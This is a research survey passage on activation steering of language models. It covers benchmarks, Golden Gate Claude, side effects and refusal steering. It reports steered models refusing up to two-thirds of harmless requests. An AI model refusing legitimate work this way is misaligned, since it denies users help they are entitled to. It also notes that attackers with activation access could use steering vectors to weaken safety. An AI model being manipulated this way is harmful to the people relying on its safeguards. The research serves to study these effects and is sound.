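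Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied a simplified model in which each concept has its own set of words. They proved that the probability of most words rises and then falls as steering strength increases, and they found the same pattern in experiments on real language models. In the simplified model, words unrelated to the concept peak at a lower strength than words that belong to it. There can therefore be a range of strengths at which the concept is prominent but the probability is still spread across different words. Beyond that range, a few tokens take nearly all the probability, and in real models these are sometimes punctuation marks.

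Normalisation causes a further problem, because it rescales the vector to a standard size. If we add 1,000*v* to two tokens with very different activations, (2, 1, 0) and (−3, 4, 0), we get (602, 801, 0) and (597, 804, 0). After rescaling to length 1, both equal *v*, (0.60, 0.80, 0), to two decimal places, so nearly all the information from the prompt is lost.

The same happens in a full model. As α grows, α*v* outweighs everything else in the stream. The later layers' contribution can't grow with it, because their input is normalised. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the logits approach LN(*v*)*W*ᵀ, which doesn't depend on the prompt. If the developer steers every token this way, the model picks each new token using the same probabilities, whatever it has already written. If one token has most of the probability, the model keeps repeating it.

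At lower strengths, the model's own output can start the repetition, since language models tend to continue a pattern that has already appeared a few times. The damage can also come from the size of the added vector rather than the concept it represents. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) reports that steering with random vectors left the text's coherence unchanged at first, then gradually lowered it as the vectors got larger.

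### The same push as a bias term

Steering is often described as leaving the weights alone, but a constant push can also be written into them. Many layers end by multiplying a vector *x* by a weight matrix *W*_out, adding a bias *b*, and adding the result to the residual stream. A bias is a list of learned numbers that stays the same for every token. If the developer adds α*v* straight afterwards, then

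*h* + (*W*_out *x* + *b*) + α*v* = *h* + *W*_out *x* + (*b* + α*v*)

A model with the new bias *b* + α*v* therefore computes exactly what the steered model computes. Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, have no bias at this point in the network, so the developer would have to add one. The code in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) does this for a Qwen model. It adds a stored vector to a layer's output, and training adjusts only that vector, leaving the rest of the layer unchanged.

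Adding a steering vector is equivalent to adding a bias only when the same vector is added at every token. A bias can't reproduce steering that applies only to the answer, or only to the last token of the prompt. Where the bias is added also matters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that a bias deeper inside a layer passes through further computation before it reaches the residual stream, so training it isn't the same as training a steering vector. In models that normalise a layer's result before adding it to the stream, the bias has to be added after the normalisation.

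A developer can't store the removal of a direction as a bias, because the amount subtracted depends on *h*. They can instead remove *v* from the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, but this removes the direction from the whole model rather than from one layer. Clamping an autoencoder feature is harder to store, because the model would need the encoder to compute the feature's current activation.

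Adding the same direction for every input seems cruder than retraining, which can change the model's response to each input differently. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) compares the two kinds of change in a method that replaces worked examples in a prompt with a small change to the model. If that change can only be a bias, the best choice is the average effect of the examples, computed by the same averaging that produces a contrast vector. A change to the weight matrix can also vary the correction with the input.

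Gröger and colleagues trained one constant vector per layer and added it at every token. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy rose from 62.0 per cent to 74.6, compared with 74.5 for LoRA. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA update about 9.2 million. Adding the same vector affects each input differently because the unchanged layers above it still process each input differently.

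This is stronger evidence for trained vectors than for steering as developers usually do it. Gröger and colleagues learned their vectors from labelled examples and added one to every layer, while a contrast vector is computed by subtraction and usually added to a single layer. They interpret the result as a sign that the vectors only helped the models use abilities they already had. Turner and colleagues similarly doubt that steering can teach a new skill. But Gröger and colleagues' constant vectors also did as well as LoRA on arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, that the models could only have learned from the training examples. A trained vector can therefore hold a little new information, although the model must already be able to use it.

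In practice, steering differs from retraining more in how easily a developer can adjust the change than in where the change is stored. As long as *v* is separate from the weights, the developer can choose the strength α for each request. They could subtract a flattery direction when a user asks for criticism of a business plan, and set α to zero when the same user asks for a translation. They can also halve α, reverse its sign, or change it halfway through an answer. Even after storing α*v* as a bias, they can undo the change exactly by subtracting α*v*.

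Training on filtered data offers no such setting. If a filter turns out to be too strict, the developer has to train the model again. A developer can weaken the effect of fine-tuning by blending the model's weights from before and after it, but only once both versions have been trained. Steering can also be part of training, in which case its effects are spread through the weights.

### Golden Gate Claude

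The best-known demonstration of steering took place in May 2024. On 21 May, Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Feature 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in other languages, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

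Researchers made the model describe itself as the bridge by holding this feature at ten times its maximum activation at every token of the prompt and the answer. They left the reconstruction error in place.

Later that week Anthropic let the public try a steered version on its website by clicking a picture of the bridge. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

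Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) records two more examples. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included bricks from the bridge, a gallon of seawater, and a step for wiping away any fog before pouring the chocolate. The website carried a warning not to expect reasonable responses, and Anthropic took the model down after about 24 hours.

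The demonstration gave good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. The researchers had identified the feature from the texts that activate it. When they turned it up in conversations unrelated to bridges, the predicted topic appeared, though they had not asked the model to play a part or trained it on extra text about the bridge. The demonstration also showed that the method works in a large commercial model, when most earlier experiments had used much smaller ones.

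Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, which is fair, since it altered a single feature out of millions. But the effect on the model's answers wasn't precise. The Golden Gate Bridge turned up in pretzel recipes and made them useless. A developer who used steering to reduce flattery would need the rest of each answer to stay intact, and the demonstration didn't test for that.

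The paper gave no success rate for steering. Its published examples were ones that worked, and its comparison with contrast vectors used only seven cases, which the researchers chose because feature steering had worked in them. They found that most features had to be set outside their normal range to produce interesting results. They suspect this is because related features usually become active together, while steering turns up only one. At about 100 times a feature's maximum, the model typically broke down and repeated the same token.

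The formula for clamping suggests that the demonstration was closer to fine-tuning than it looks, although Anthropic contrasted the two. In the paper's example, the researchers held a feature at ten times its normal maximum. Since the feature normally lies between zero and that maximum, the clamp added between nine and ten times the maximum at every token, which is nearly constant. Anthropic could have stored a very similar change as a bias. The main difference is how the researchers arrived at the change, since they chose a feature they could interpret and didn't need any examples of a model that talks about bridges.

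Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to repeat the experiment on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by steering it with an Eiffel Tower feature from layer 15. The effect depended on the steering strength and the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. At still higher strengths, it wrote strings of the letter "E".

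The highest activation of this feature in the training data was 4.77, so ten times the maximum would be about 48. Louapre found that strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and he couldn't explain why Anthropic had been able to use much higher strengths. Part of the reason may be that a feature's maximum is a poor unit for comparing models. Activations at layer 15 of this Llama model have a length of roughly 15, so a steering vector of length 48 would be about three times as long as the activation it was added to. The best strength was about half the length of the activations. Clamping the feature worked better than adding a fixed amount, but instructing the model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer worked better than either.

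## How reliably does steering produce the intended behaviour?

Researchers usually check that a steered answer contains the intended concept, still addresses the user's instruction, and is fluent. If they checked only for the concept of a bridge, an answer that repeats the word "bridge" 200 times would pass.

In the scoring system that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AxBench*, a judging model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept (*C*), instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The harmonic mean combines them:

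overall score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. Suppose a developer steers a model towards bridges at increasing strengths and gets these scores:

| Steering | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
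| Too strong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Going from moderate to strong steering doubles the concept score but lowers the overall score, because the answer becomes less relevant and less fluent. With an ordinary average, strong steering would score no better than no steering.

The lowest possible overall score above zero is 1, for an answer that gets 1 on every point. A method's average score therefore sets an upper limit on the share of its answers that scored above zero. If the average is 0.4, that share is at most 40 per cent.

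The instruction score only measures whether the answer is on topic, so a wrong answer can still get 2. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AxBench team compared the judge with five people, who each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, and people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge is thus about as good as one more person, but people agreed only moderately about which answers were successful. Some concepts are also hard to score. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* left punctuation marks out of its human study because successful steering towards them looks the same as damaged text.

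### AxBench

AxBench, published in January 2025, was the first large comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from feature labels in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoder dictionaries for Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary answers from the model they planned to steer. They then steered two Gemma 2 models, with about two and nine billion weights, while the models answered ten everyday instructions per concept.

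The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method. For each concept, they picked the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. For prompting, they put a short prompt about the concept, written by another model, before the instruction. For the fine-tuning methods, they trained on the 72 answers that contained the concept, which is a small case of curated fine-tuning.

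The table gives average overall scores, out of 2, for methods applied at layer 20. The choice of layer does not affect prompting or full fine-tuning.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trains a small correction to the activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA (trains a small update to the weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
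| ReFT-r1 (trains a single steering direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Contrast vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Across both models and two layers in each, contrast vectors averaged 0.239 and SAE features 0.165, so at most 24 per cent of the answers steered with contrast vectors, and 17 per cent of those steered with SAE features, scored above zero. Contrast vectors did better than SAE features on about 59 per cent of the concepts, counting ties as half.

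Wu and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a classifier that tells text with the concept from text without it. The probe was among the best detectors in the benchmark, but steering with the direction it learned scored only 0.098.

The prompting result has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 on the larger model with new prompts averaging 93 tokens.

AxBench favours prompting in some ways, however. The task is to bring up a given topic whether or not it fits the question, and a direct instruction is a natural way to ask for that. Many of the concepts are narrow, because the automatic labels tend to describe particular words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the low SAE scores. The benchmark also tests only whether a method can add something to a model's output, so a high score is weak evidence that the method can reduce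 a tendency such as flattery.

### Have later methods caught up with prompting?

Some trained steering methods now score higher than prompting on AxBench, but simple steering directions still score much lower. Even after filtering SAE features, Arad and colleagues got a score of 0.546, about half of what prompting achieved on the same model.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that SAE features can outperform simple baselines. It tested each feature at 20 strengths and used the best one, whereas prompting had no setting to adjust. Choosing the best of many noisy scores raises the result even if the method is no better, unless researchers retest the chosen strength on new instructions.

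The trained methods improved more. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them at layer 20. RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It scored 0.606 on the smaller model and 0.892 on the larger. HyperSteer uses a separate network to turn a description of a concept into a steering vector. It scored 0.742 and 1.091, slightly above prompting in both models.

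Jin and colleagues' own method, FLAS, departs further from the simple formula *h* + α*v*. They trained a network that takes the concept's description and the current activations as input, then moves the activations in three small steps. The direction can change at each step and from one token to the next. On concepts not seen in training, FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting 1.091. The gap on the larger model could be due to chance, since the uncertainty in the smaller model's FLAS score alone was about 0.05 either way.

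A version with a single step scored only 0.837 on the smaller model, so the extra steps mattered. But FLAS loses much of steering's usual advantage of needing little training. Its network has 98 million trainable weights for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger. It was trained on about 16,000 concepts, and versions trained on 1,900 or fewer did worse than prompting.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest why adding the same vector at every token works poorly. They treated prompting as a kind of steering and measured its effect on each token. After a model had written an answer with a steering prompt, they ran the same answer through the model without that prompt and calculated the difference in activations. When they prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A fixed vector therefore makes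 a large change at many tokens where a prompt would make almost none.

They replaced the fixed strength with one that depends on the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + α × ReLU(*h*·*w* + *b*) × *v*

Training sets the direction *v*, the weights *w* and the offset *b*. If *h*·*w* + *b* is −0.5 at one token and 1.5 at another, steering adds nothing at the first and 1.5α*v* at the second. Heyman and Vandeputte trained this formula to imitate prompting. They could leave out answers where the prompt had failed, so steering can work better than the prompt it imitates. They report that their best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench.

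Fine-tuning has improved too. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA on the same 500 concepts with the smaller Gemma model and scored 0.914, compared with the 0.641 AxBench had reported for LoRA. Their constant vectors, one at each layer, scored 0.867. The gap between the two LoRA scores is more than five times the gap between LoRA and the constant vectors, so a low score in one paper may reflect the training settings more than the method.

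In the broadest comparison, from October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models and measured eleven kinds of side effect as well as the concept score. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer, beat prompting on the AxBench score. On the larger model it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, but the eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12 per cent of their range.

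No steering method got a higher concept score than prompting without also causing more side effects. This result doesn't depend much on how one weights the different side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99 per cent of them no method beat prompting on both counts. The share fell to about 90 per cent when the weightings put nearly all the emphasis on a few measures.

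So prompting still gives the best balance, but the best steering methods can produce a concept more strongly if the developer accepts the damage. Most of these comparisons use Gemma 2 models from 2024, which are small by current standards. In AxBench, prompting improved more with the larger model than contrast vectors or SAE features did, so its advantage over those two methods may be greater in today's models.

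### Does it work for every prompt?

An average can hide cases in which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect. If a vector raises a trait by 2 points on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 point on three, the average is a rise of 1.1 points, even though steering made three of the ten answers worse. Braun calls this a central problem with contrast vectors, and studied it using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat.

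Braun found that higher agreement among the training pairs was one predictor of more reliable steering. The contrast vector is the average of the differences within these pairs. Suppose two pairs give differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. If the differences were (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average would still be (1, 0), but each would have a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, so the vector would describe neither pair well.

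Braun's other predictor is *d*′, the separation between the two groups of texts along the vector. He concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. If so, collecting more pairs will not make such a behaviour easy to steer. Changing the wording of the training prompts did not help much either. The seven kinds of prompt Braun compared produced vectors that pointed in different directions, but these performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same datasets.

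Changing the language of the user's request is a harder test. Yang, Jiang and colleagues set up each method with English examples, then gave the smaller Gemma model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much each method raised the concept score and how much of its gain in overall score remained in the other languages.

| Method | Rise in concept score, English | Rise in concept score, other languages | Overall gain kept |
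|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 92% |
| Contrast vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 43% |

The contrast vector made the concept appear just as often in the other languages, but it did more than twice as much harm to relevance and fluency. FLAS lost most of its effect on the concept in those languages, so its high score on new concepts in English did not guarantee that it would work on new kinds of prompt.

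A similar weakness may affect scores within AxBench. The benchmark draws its training instructions from text, code or mathematics depending on the concept, and steering scores differ considerably between those groups. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* suggests that trained methods perform worse when the test instructions come from a different source, while prompting does not depend on training examples.

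### Which behaviours are easiest to steer?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they made a contrast vector from five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, each combined with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also prompted the same model to take on the behaviour.

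| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The remaining group, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could make the model use double spacing, but it was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

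Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. A vector might make the answers sound more scientific without adding facts about Curie's life. This is encouraging for the developer with the flattering model, because flattery is a tendency. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, though, so a different layer might have worked better for public figures.

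The scores in the table also don't measure the quality of the answers. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance, compared with roughly 80. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include steering strengths that a careful developer wouldn't choose. But a personality score of 90.8 is less impressive if many of the answers didn't address the question. Incoherent text could even raise some scores. Steering increased hallucination (invented claims) by more than 60 points over prompting, and a judge may find it hard to tell intended hallucination from an answer that has become incoherent.

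As steering strength increased, most traits became more pronounced and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. For the vegan persona, vectors made from more examples could be applied more strongly before the answers became incoherent.

Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the two groups of examples were and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045). This seems to contradict Braun, but the two studies used different measures and tests. Braun divided the gap between the groups by the spread within them and looked at choices between two answers, whereas Bas and Novak used the gap alone and rated free text. A developer can reasonably use Braun's measure as a warning sign, but still has to test the vector on the kind of answers the model will write.

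### Tuning the Eiffel Tower model

The Eiffel Tower experiment of November 2025 shows how hard it can be to find a good steering strength even for one concept. It tested a range of strengths on 50 instructions, using the three AxBench scores and a different judging model. The concept score began to rise at about the strength where fluency and relevance dropped abruptly, leaving only a narrow usable range.

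The model steered at the best strength then got the following scores on 400 instructions. The plain prompt was an instruction to the unsteered model to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

| Method | Fluency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature at its best strength | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Plain prompt | 1.55 | 1.67 |

The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept and 1.35 for instruction. An answer with the average result on all three scores would have an overall score of about 1.0, but the actual overall average was 0.44 because the failures were unevenly spread. At least 56 per cent of the answers must have scored zero on at least one of the three, while the rest were usable or better. The same setting was too weak for some instructions and too strong for others.

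Clamping improved the results, although AxBench had found it worse than adding a fixed amount in Gemma models. Making the model less likely to reuse words and its word choice less random also helped, by reducing the repetition that caused much of the damage. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers was only slightly better than steering one, possibly because the features had much the same effect. Even with these changes, steering did not come close to matching the prompt. However, the prompted answers often seemed to mention the tower just to satisfy the instruction, a fault the scores didn't reflect.

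### What do people use steering for?

A developer who can get the same result from an instruction has little reason to steer. Steering is more attractive when the developer needs to finely adjust the strength of a behaviour, which a prompt doesn't directly allow, or when a user might override the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.

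Steering is also useful in research, where the steered model doesn't have to be good enough for customers. If adding a direction changes the behaviour as expected, that is evidence that the direction is related to the behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which uses interpretability to study the data for a model's later training, tested its directions this way. It used judges modelled on AxBench and, for most methods, reported the best result from six strengths. Such a test can show that a direction has an effect at some strength, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would behave at one fixed setting.

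Bas and Novak suggest safety testing as another use for steering vectors. Their vectors readily increased sycophancy and power-seeking, so testers could use similar ones to bring out bad behaviour deliberately, or use the directions to detect it while a model runs. An attacker with access to a model's activations could use the same vectors to make the model less safe.

When steering is released to the public, the steered model's answers have to be useful. Golden Gate Claude was a brief demonstration rather than a product. In early 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered developers a trial version of Auto Steer, which turned a request such as "be funny" into changes to several SAE features. Developers could use it to build products, but the tool's existence doesn't show how many did.

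## What else changes when a feature is turned up?

A developer who steers a model to be funnier also needs to know whether its answers have become less accurate or more biased. Unintended changes in behaviour like these are called off-target effects, and the geometry of activations gives a reason to expect them.

### Overlapping directions

A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose *v* is the direction for humour and *u* is the direction for informality. Each has length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. Adding 5*v* to *h* changes the position of *h* along *u* by

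(*h* + 5*v*)·*u* − *h*·*u* = 5 × (*v*·*u*) = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5

The developer wanted only more humour, but has also moved the activations towards informality. If the cosine were −0.3, the activations would have moved away from informality by the same amount.

Unrelated concepts usually overlap much less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016, which would give a shift of only 0.08, although such small shifts occur along a great many directions at once. Concepts that often appear together in the training text may overlap more.

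The developer could subtract the overlap, as with length in the flattery vector, and steer with *v* − 0.3*u*. But this only prevents a shift along *u* at the steered layer. The added humour may still make the answer less formal through its effect on later layers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* cites an earlier study in which steering vectors interfered with each other even after researchers had made them perpendicular.

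The same paper measured how much of the problem comes from overlap. The researchers made contrast vectors for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen 2.5 model, and kept the roughly 50 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. They steered with each vector at five strengths and had another model score every answer on all 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random directions moved it by about 0.007.

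Overlap between vectors is a reason to expect side effects, but it does not predict well which ones will occur. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23 per cent. One problem is that the cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one the developer steers with, while the effects often differ. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign.

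Many of the side effects were also related. About 64 per cent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model either took initiative and explained at length or gave short answers. A developer who finds thirty side effects may be seeing a few broad changes that affect many scores. The scores are also less certain than they look, because human raters reproduced the judging model's ordering for only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

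### Anthropic's test of 29 features

In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported the first results from a more systematic test on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics from the dictionary of 34 million, and added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. For bias, they used BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

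The model's ability changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. All 29 features shared this "sweet spot", which surprised the researchers. In an example from Durmus (2024), *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, the model had to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at strength 5, it wrote "she" and added a note about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

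Even within the safe range, moving the same feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. The feature is active on discussions of gender bias, but you can't tell from its label whether turning it up will make the model more or less biased. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have put too much emphasis on gender. The rise in age bias is harder to explain, because the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.

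The political results were partly as expected. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and turning up one for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47 per cent. However, the abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the immigration feature raised them by only 3.9 per cent. The immigration feature was labelled as being about foreigners taking jobs from native workers, so it may have been too narrow for general questions on immigration. That would explain its weak effect, but not why the abortion feature changed answers on immigration.

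One explanation is that Claude associated the two sets of opinions before anyone steered it. Durmus tested this indirectly with prompts instead of features. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3 per cent of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5 per cent of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. This 35-point difference is larger than the one the abortion feature produced, so effects that cross from one topic to another aren't unique to steering. The share also didn't fall steadily as the prompted support for abortion rights grew, since a prompt for strong support gave 40.9 per cent.

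The most promising result came from two features labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. At strength 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature reduced the overall score by about 3 per cent, age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent, while accuracy on BBQ held steady. The "neutrality" feature slightly lowered accuracy. As with the contrast vectors in *Beyond Bias Scores*, the bias scores may have fallen only because the model chose "unknown" more often.

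A third feature, for political neutrality, has a similar problem. Turning it up raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent. Anthropic treats 50 per cent as neutral, but a model that picked between the two answers at random would also score 50.

Anthropic lists several limits to the study. All the tests were multiple choice, so they are weak evidence about bias in ordinary conversation. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only 10 samples per question. If the true probability is 50 per cent, an estimate from 10 samples will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise, but small effects remain hard to detect. The researchers also steered the model while it processed the question, not just while it answered, so a feature could change how the model understood the question. They suggested steering only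 during the answer but did not test this.

The 29 features were a tiny and deliberately chosen part of the dictionary, and the study didn't compare them with contrast vectors. It gives good evidence that off-target effects occur in a large commercial model at strengths that leave MMLU scores almost unchanged, but it doesn't estimate how common those effects are.

### The cost of making a model refuse

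In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model refuse harmful requests by steering it. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training, and trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on its sixth layer. Then they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens.

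The researchers looked for features that caused refusals by turning up candidate features and testing the model on 250 questions. They kept the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect, and clamped it at 10 or 12. The table gives percentages. The first two columns come from WildGuard, a set of prompts that includes attempts to trick the model. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
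|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Instruction to consider safety | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

With the feature turned up to 12, the model refused nearly every harmful request, but also more than two-thirds of the harmless ones. Its MMLU score was not far above the 25 per cent it would get by guessing.

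The steered model got more benchmark questions wrong, even in subjects as harmless as mathematics, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a benchmark question, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower scores.

They then checked whether the damage was specific to the refusal feature. Turning up a feature for Western philosophy did at least as much damage. The model claimed, for example, that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from their steering method rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

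The same trade-off appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering raised refusals of harmful WildGuard requests from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones from 3.1 to 11.9 per cent. The model's MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 59.1.

The instruction worked better than steering against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It reduced their average success rate from 55.9 to 29.4 per cent, with almost no loss on the benchmarks, while steering at 12 reduced it to 32.6 per cent. Against single prompts, however, steering worked much better than the instruction.

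Refusal steering may not have to cause as much damage as these results suggest. The sixth layer is early in the model, and the researchers chose it because the autoencoder had by far the lowest training loss there, not because it was the best place to steer. They also note that a larger dictionary might contain more precise features.

### Harm that ordinary benchmarks miss

A model can keep its reasoning ability while other behaviour changes considerably. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods. All five used directions from contrasting examples rather than autoencoder features. They tried to remove refusals and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. After each attempt, they tested the model on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour.

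They measured side effects with a score called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the area the researchers meant to change. Suppose there are four such datasets, and steering lowers the score on one by 20 points without affecting the rest. The entanglement is then √(400/4) = 10 points, compared with a plain average of 5. Squaring gives large changes more weight and treats rises and falls alike, so the measure reflects the size of the changes but not whether they were harmful.

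The researchers also rejected any steering setting that changed ordinary answers too much. They compared next-token probabilities with and without steering, using a measure called KL divergence, and set the limit at an average of 0.1. If a model gave two words equal chances, steering would reach that limit by moving them to roughly 71 and 29 per cent.

With this safeguard, average entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 per cent whichever behaviour they steered. The largest side effects were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviours such as sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Entanglement in these areas was above 10 per cent in Llama and about 5 per cent in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour score fell by 76 per cent.

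Some changes had no obvious connection to the intended one. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political opinions, by up to 28 per cent to the left in one model and 25 per cent to the right in another. Improving the score for one kind of bias could worsen the score for the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* cites earlier studies which found that steering for a harmless aim can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

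The intended changes were often modest. Siu and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, and steering against bias always closed less than 20 per cent of it. They suggest that the models may already have been close to unbiased on these tests, or that current methods are poor at making subtle changes.

The results for reasoning need not contradict the heavy losses in Phi-3 Mini, because the studies used different directions and only *SteeringSafety* screened out settings that disturbed ordinary text. Careful tuning may well protect a model's reasoning, but it did not protect its social behaviour, which matters to a developer who wants less flattery. A change meant to reduce hallucination could make the model more sycophantic while its MMLU score stays the same.

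### Race in clinical notes

The effects of a feature can also depend on how realistic the task is. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used hospital discharge summaries to look for race-related features in two Gemma 2 models. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned the patient's race. In both models, the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

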